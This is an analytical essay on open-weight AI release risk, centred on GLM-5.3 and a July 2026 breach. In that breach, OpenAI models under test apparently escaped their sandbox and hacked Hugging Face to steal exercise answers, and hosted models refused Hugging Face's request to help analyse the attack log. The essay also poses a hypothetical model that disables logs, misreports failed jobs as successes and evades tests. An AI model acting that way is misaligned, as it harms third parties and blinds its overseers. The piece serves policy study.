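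Z.AI at first let only trusted partners use GLM-5.3, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The company also launched a service that used the model to look for weaknesses in people's code, so defenders could benefit before attackers had the weights. It then widened access through an API and published the weights on 28 August.

Z.AI said it had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities, according to the Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (IT之家, 2026). It also replaced the MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2 with one that requires companies with annual revenue above $10 billion to go through a security review before they offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. Very few companies are that large, and criminals would ignore the condition.

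Z.AI noticed a danger and slowed down, as a developer should. But two weeks is a short time to examine a model that nobody can withdraw once it is released, and outsiders kept finding problems afterward.

A month later, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it competes with Z.AI and the post compares GLM-5.3 unfavourably with Claude models. Anthropic also acknowledges that defenders can use GLM-5.3's abilities. Better refusals would have helped mainly with the hosted version and unskilled users, because skilled users could remove them from a downloaded copy.

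At the end of October, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 complex simulated cyberattacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

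These findings would have been more useful in August. If Z.AI's testers already had similar findings, the company released the weights anyway, perhaps because it thought defenders would gain more than attackers. Otherwise, two weeks was not enough time to get them.

### Does permanence make developers more careful?

A developer might check a model more thoroughly if it cannot take the model back. OpenAI gave this reason in July 2025 for delaying its open-weight model, which it had planned to release the following week. Sam Altman announced that the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the gpt-oss models on 5 August.

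Altman's explanation is believable, although outsiders cannot tell whether it was the only reason. OpenAI had already postponed the model once, in June, and Altman had attributed that delay to an unexpected research result. The worst-case tests were under way before the July announcement. Wallace and colleagues write that SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 came out, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 on the day of that announcement. OpenAI therefore seems to have started planning before the July delay for the fact that released weights cannot be recalled.

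In April, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts, but three months later it held back a finished model for more tests. One explanation is that the second release would have been permanent. Another is that OpenAI was worried about biological weapons in the second case, a much more serious matter than flattery. The embarrassment in April may also have made the company more cautious in general.

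Z.AI has since helped write rules for such decisions. In November 2026 it published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation. The framework is meant for open-weight models that come close to the best available in some dangerous area. It recommends lower limits on dangerous capability for these models than for hosted ones, because more people can misuse them and the developer cannot supervise their use.

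The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions without safeguards | Publishes the weights with normal documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra precautions | Restricts access or releases the model in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line", such as one for biological or cyber threats | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

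Z.AI and Concordia AI also consider what should happen if a developer moves a model into the red zone after publishing it. They say the response must then shift to the "ecosystem", because the developer can no longer suspend the release. Elsewhere in the framework, they discuss such measures, including access controls on hosting platforms and methods for tracing derivatives. They also describe ways to make society harder to harm, such as having DNA manufacturers check customers' orders. These measures could reduce the damage, but they depend on many other people acting, and the original weights would remain in use.

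A developer that follows the framework would be more careful because a release is permanent. But the framework's recommendations carry no penalties. Z.AI wrote the framework after publishing GLM-5.3, and it is too early to know whether the company would suspend a valuable release because of it.

Developers may also take less care. A delay loses them time and publicity, while other people suffer most of the harm from a bad release. Permanence adds to that harm but doesn't necessarily make the consequences worse for the developer. A company that hosts a model also has to deal with its faults every day, through complaints and the risk that a regulator will shut it down, whereas a company that publishes weights may never hear what people do with them.

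Even a company with strict rules can fail to apply them, as Microsoft did when its researchers released WizardLM-2 without a required toxicity test.

Competition probably adds to the pressure. Zhang writes that commercial and geopolitical rivalry discourages any one developer from holding back, but he mentions this only in passing and does not test it. GLM-5.3 is a plausible example. According to IT之家, it tied with Kimi K3 for first place among open models on one widely used ranking, so a long delay might have sent users to a rival. Nobody outside Z.AI knows whether that risk affected the release date.

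Rival releases can also make a developer's own release easier to justify. OpenAI put a lot of weight on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available, and each new open-weight model raises the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small steps could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release seeming to matter much, and recommended that developers also consider the total risk.

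### How many developers publish safety tests?

The best available count of developers' precautions comes from Casper and colleagues. In October 2025, they identified the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model that year. They then checked the technical report for each organisation's most popular model for five kinds of precaution.

| Precaution | Reports that mention it, out of 10 |
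|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Methods for tracing the model and its derivatives | 0 |

Only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss included tampering tests. Two of the six mentions of training data are only one to three sentences long, and some of the six concern later safety training, not the main body of text from which a model gets most of its knowledge. Casper and colleagues also looked at image and video models often used for deepfakes. Of the reports on these models, only those for Flux and Alibaba's Wan mentioned choosing data for safety.

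The count covers only what developers reported, and Casper and colleagues note that "no mention" does not mean a developer failed to take a precaution. Some of the models were also small. LLaDA-8B, for example, has about eight billion weights, and expecting a million-dollar simulated attack on every model of that size would be excessive. The framework from Z.AI and Concordia AI recommends lighter checks for models well below the frontier.

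That excuse doesn't apply to DeepSeek-R1, which was among the most capable open-weight models of 2025. DeepSeek mentioned none of the five precautions in its report on the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1, and that Meta generally did not publish figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. If these companies ran thorough tests in private, people who downloaded the models could not check the results.

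There are signs of improvement since then. The developers of Apertus, a family of multilingual models whose training data and weights are both public, take each model they are considering for release and make a version that no longer refuses requests. They test that version themselves and give outside evaluators access to it, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). A single risk can block the release if it is both likely and severe. In the October 2025 count, Z.AI's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five precautions, but less than a year later the company released GLM-5.3 in stages.

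Such cases still seem to be exceptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes worst-case testing of open-weight models as uncommon, although it relies partly on work by Casper and colleagues. Nobody seems to have repeated their count for 2026 models.

The evidence suggests that some developers are more careful with some models because a release can't be undone, mainly when they already expect a particular danger, but careful testing has not become normal. Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to build strong safeguards for open-weight models, partly because attackers can eventually get past any of them. They add that some major developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith testing by outsiders.

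### Correcting the next model

A developer that discovers a fault after publishing the weights can still correct it in later models. Z.AI could use Irregular's findings when it trains its next model, or keep that model on its own servers until it has solved the problem. Neither step would change the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

OpenAI corrected the model people were using by restoring the earlier GPT-4o, but when Stability AI filtered the data for Stable Diffusion 2, the earlier versions stayed as they were.

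Correcting the next model is also slower. OpenAI could roll GPT-4o back quickly because it already had a version it trusted. If the fault comes from the training data, the developer may have to train a new model from scratch. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its data filter failed, and then have to start again.

Developers also need to test the repaired model. Z.AI and Concordia AI recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a developer makes a major change to a model's data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. Fixing one fault can easily introduce another, and the developer cannot recall the new weights after publishing them either.

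## How much does it matter that released weights cannot be recalled?

A developer can't recall faulty weights after publishing them, but this matters much only if a recall would have prevented much harm. If everyone who wanted to misuse a model could immediately switch to an equally good one, recalling it would achieve almost nothing. Supporters of open-weight models make roughly this argument.

### How much harm would a recall prevent?

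Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give the most careful version. The 25 authors include Percy Liang, who had circulated the statement against GPT-4chan's deployment, and Joelle Pineau of Meta. They accept that nobody can revoke existing copies of a model, but they think the debate should be about marginal risk, measured against hosted models, older software or a web search. They propose six steps for working this out:

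1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government agency need separate analyses.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models. People were sending scam emails long before anyone could download a language model.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against abuse images.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds very little, even if the subject is dangerous.
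5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against whatever is new, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats and reached opposite conclusions. The first threat was the use of AI to find weaknesses in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find the weaknesses first. The team knew of no case of criminals succeeding with an open-weight model, and judged the marginal risk to be low.

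The second threat was fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop and face-swapping programs already existed, but open weights let someone fine-tune a model on images of a particular woman and pass it to people with no skill. Many image models run on a phone or a laptop, so the team thought stopping their spread was generally infeasible. They judged the marginal risk considerable.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those six had not shown that open-weight models increased the risk of misuse, though their findings could still be correct.

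Marginal risk also limits what a recall could achieve. Suppose criminals would cause 100 units of harm in a year with a model available and 97 without it, because most would use something else. A perfect recall would then prevent only 3 units.

These estimates go out of date quickly. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people little more help toward a biological attack than the internet did. Bengio and colleagues report that the following year, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The low estimates may still hold for 2024 models, which are weak by current standards, but a developer cannot reuse them for a new release.

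### How far behind are open-weight models?

A copy of an old model keeps working, but other models overtake it. An unrecallable copy matters less if the people defending against misuse have better models than the people attempting it. How much less depends partly on the gap between hosted and open-weight models, which several groups measured in 2026.

At the start of December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind hosted models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap by taking the open-weight model's score on an index for comparing models over time and finding the first publicly available hosted model to score as high. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before 3 December. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day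 until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models trailed hosted ones by an average of four months between January and May, or six months under a stricter definition of catching up. It warned that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that are not public and companies don't always release their best hosted models.

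The gap seems somewhat wider for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts it at four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI tested, matched a four-month-old hosted model on short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a hosted model almost seven months older. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real attack would be harder.

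The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as equal to that of a hosted model from four months earlier. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that gap for GLM-5.3. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American test found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at writing the hardest exploits.

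A gap of a few months gives defenders some time. AISI describes it as a period when people with access to the best hosted models can find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But a few months is a short time to repair the world's software, and the work has to start again with every advance. If the gap stays near three months, then by about March, downloadable models that nobody can recall will be able to do whatever a hosted model can do today.

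The open-weight models are also cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with the comparable hosted models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker whose model is six months behind can therefore make more attempts for the same money.

### Outside repair and the July 2026 breach

Public weights also help people find faults. Kapoor and colleagues argue that outside researchers and journalists often notice problems that developers miss, especially when the people harmed are unlike those who built the system. Some of this work requires access to the weights. AISI has a team that does this kind of safety research.

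Outsiders can also repair an open-weight model. Someone who finds a fault can fine-tune a corrected version and publish it, even if the developer has lost interest or gone out of business. With a hosted model, they would have to persuade the host to fix it.

This works only if somebody has the skill and time. It can also go wrong, because fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens its safeguards by accident, as Z.AI and Concordia AI point out in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Researchers may also need the training data to find out where a bias came from. Finally, people may never install the corrected version, which is one more derivative of the model.

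The best example of copies helping defenders comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's servers run hidden commands. The intruder then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents ran the entire attack, which left a log of more than 17,000 events.

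Hugging Face first tried to read the log with leading hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish a victim investigating a break-in from a criminal planning one. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers, so none of the stolen credentials in the log had to be sent outside. They used the model to reconstruct the order of events, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. According to Fortune (2026), the choice of a Chinese model attracted more attention than the attack.

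Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on a set of hacking exercises, with some of their safeguards turned down. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to keep them off the internet, got online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercises.

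Hosted models carried out the attack on Hugging Face and other hosted models refused to help the company, but an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did help. This strongly supports having a model that nobody else can switch off. If Z.AI had been able to disable every copy of GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would have needed Z.AI's permission to use it during the emergency.

The case has limits, however. Hugging Face had servers that could run a large model, but many victims would not. GLM-5.2 could also help criminals for the same reason it helped Hugging Face, since CAISI found that its safeguards allow it to help develop attacks. Companies that host models can also approve defenders in advance, and OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations fuller access to its models' hacking abilities. Even Hugging Face, whose business depends on open-weight models, wrote that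 the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Faults that stay in circulation

Kapoor and colleagues list variety as one benefit of open-weight models. If many companies adapt models in their own ways, a single fault is less likely to affect all of them. Z.AI and Concordia AI worry that when a large share of products is built on a few base models, a flaw in one of those models can cause failures in many places at once.

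Fine-tuning may remove a fault in a released model or leave it in place, depending on the fault. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service will probably notice if it is rude and train the rudeness out. It won't train out a weakness it doesn't know about, so hidden faults are the most likely to pass into derivatives.

If the developer later corrects the base model, the derivatives do not change. Users of a derivative get the correction only if its maker repeats the fine-tuning on the corrected weights and they then switch to the new version. Both steps are voluntary, and people who build on downloaded models replace them much less often than they replace other software.

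When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss, they pointed out a weakness in judging models by marginal risk. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up. Suppose a developer may publish a model if it raises the total risk by no more than 5%. Ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise the risk by as much as 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Twenty could raise it by as much as 165%.

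Recalling any one of those twenty models would do little, because nineteen others would remain, so the same reasoning can make every recall look pointless. Recalling all twenty, however, could undo the whole increase. Since developers cannot recall them, the total can come down only if defences improve or people stop using the models.

Developers could partly remedy this by measuring each release against a fixed point, such as the models available two years earlier. Kapoor and colleagues allow for different baselines, and Z.AI and Concordia AI recommend that developers regularly review the cumulative trend. Neither practice would undo a release, but a developer could see the total growing before adding to it.

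The claim that old models fall behind is also more reassuring for some dangers than for others. An old model loses much of its value to hackers once defenders have used a newer one to repair the weaknesses the old one can find, although many organisations are slow to install repairs. But a model that could make a convincing fake nude picture of a classmate in 2023 still can, and better models don't help the victim. This is one reason Stable Diffusion 1.5 has remained a problem for so long. Kapoor and colleagues expected this, writing that even if future models had strong safeguards, "already-released models will continue to be misused".

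Help with a biological weapon would probably be more like the second case. A model good enough to get a novice through the difficult steps will still be good enough five years later, unless other barriers, such as checks on DNA orders, have become stronger.

### What if the fault is in the model's aims?

Most of these dangers come from people who want to do harm, but a misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, even when the user is honest. The July breach is a fairly clear example. OpenAI wanted its models to solve hacking exercises, and the models broke into another company to get the answers.

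Kapoor and colleagues designed their method to assess deliberate misuse. They set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, and acknowledged that their framework does not cover risks that nobody yet understands. A misalignment found only after release would often be such a risk.

Extending marginal risk to misalignment also reverses one of its main conclusions. The existence of alternatives makes a recall less useful against criminals, who will look for another model that can do the same harm. But if the problem is misalignment, good alternatives make a recall more useful, because honest users will look for a model that works properly. On the other hand, honest users want the fault fixed and may well install a repair voluntarily, which a criminal would not do.

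In a hypothetical case, companies use a model for long programming jobs. Its training rewarded it for finishing jobs, and it has learned to treat monitoring software as an obstacle. It passed its safety tests because it could often tell that it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common. Six months after the launch, when 1,000 companies are using the model, an engineer discovers that it has been switching off logs and reporting failed jobs as successes.

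| Step | If the model is hosted | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the fault | The developer searches its own records for similar cases | The developer asks users for reports, and anyone can test the weights |
| Finding the cause | The developer and the experts it invites study the weights | Any laboratory can study them |
| Stopping the harm | The developer switches the model off or restores an earlier version | The developer issues a warning and asks platforms to remove the files |
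| Repairing the model | The developer retrains and tests it | The developer or an outsider retrains and tests it |
| Delivering the repair | All 1,000 companies get it at once | Each company decides whether to install it |
| Correcting derivatives | The developer can update or disable any versions on its servers | Each maker has to rebuild its own version |

The first two steps may well go better with public weights, because more people can look for the fault and they don't need the developer's permission. If outsiders were good enough at finding it, they might do so after two months instead of six, which would spare users four months of harm in both columns.

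From the third step onwards the hosted model has a large advantage. After the July breach OpenAI, which had the only copies of the prototype, deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. The decision was easier because no customer relied on the prototype. A host with 1,000 business customers would be under pressure to keep the service running, and after six months the earlier version might be badly out of date or have the same fault. But once it decides to act, the host can stop every customer's use within about a day.

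With public weights, the number of companies still using the faulty model depends on how quickly they replace it. If a fifth of those still using it replace it each month, 262 of the 1,000 will be using it six months after the warning and 69 after a year. If half replace it each month, about 16 will still be using it after six months. These rates are invented, and companies would surely respond faster to a frightening warning than to a routine update. Even so, the slowest companies might be those that pay least attention to what the model is doing, and they are the ones it could harm most.

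The capability gap between hosted and open-weight models also matters here. Suppose this kind of misalignment appears only in models above a certain level of ability. Hosted models would reach that level first, so their developers might discover the problem in time to warn everyone else. But if open-weight models are three months behind and the fault takes six months to discover, equally capable open-weight models will have been public for three months before the warning comes. With a one-year gap, the warning would come six months before those models were released. Another company's model might not have the fault, but developers who use similar training methods could easily produce similar faults.

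### Is there evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely?

The worst outcome of misalignment is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Z.AI and Concordia AI deliberately leave this danger out of their framework's list of risks. They write that there is "no substantial evidence" that releasing a model's weights makes the danger worse than keeping the model hosted would, and that they will add it if such evidence appears.

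There are good reasons for this position. The July breach, the most serious known case of models escaping a developer's restrictions, involved hosted models. A system able to evade human control altogether would probably be among the most capable, and the most capable systems are hosted too. Public weights also let independent researchers look for dangerous aims before a model is powerful enough to act on them.

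But a lack of evidence is weak reassurance about an event that has not happened with any kind of model. Z.AI also publishes open-weight models, so it benefits from this conclusion. The framework also contains much of the opposing argument. In the part on accidents, Z.AI and Concordia AI warn that flaws in a base model can spread to many products, such as an ability to game monitoring after release. They add that nobody can make users adopt a fix. Loss of control could plausibly begin with a model that games its monitoring and stays in use after its developer has found the fault.

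The framework does not specify what evidence would change its conclusions, but experiments could provide some. Researchers could give a model a harmless hidden aim, let other people fine-tune it for ordinary purposes, and check how often the aim survives in the derivatives. If it usually survived, one bad release could produce thousands of misaligned models. Researchers could also test whether an AI agent can rent a server, download its own public weights and start another copy. An open-weight model could get its weights as easily as anyone else, without having to steal them as a hosted model would.

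More direct evidence would be a real case where misalignment in an open-weight model kept causing harm long after the developer published a fix, whereas the host of a closed model could have ended the same harm in a day. No such case seems to be public, though one would be hard to spot among copies that nobody monitors.
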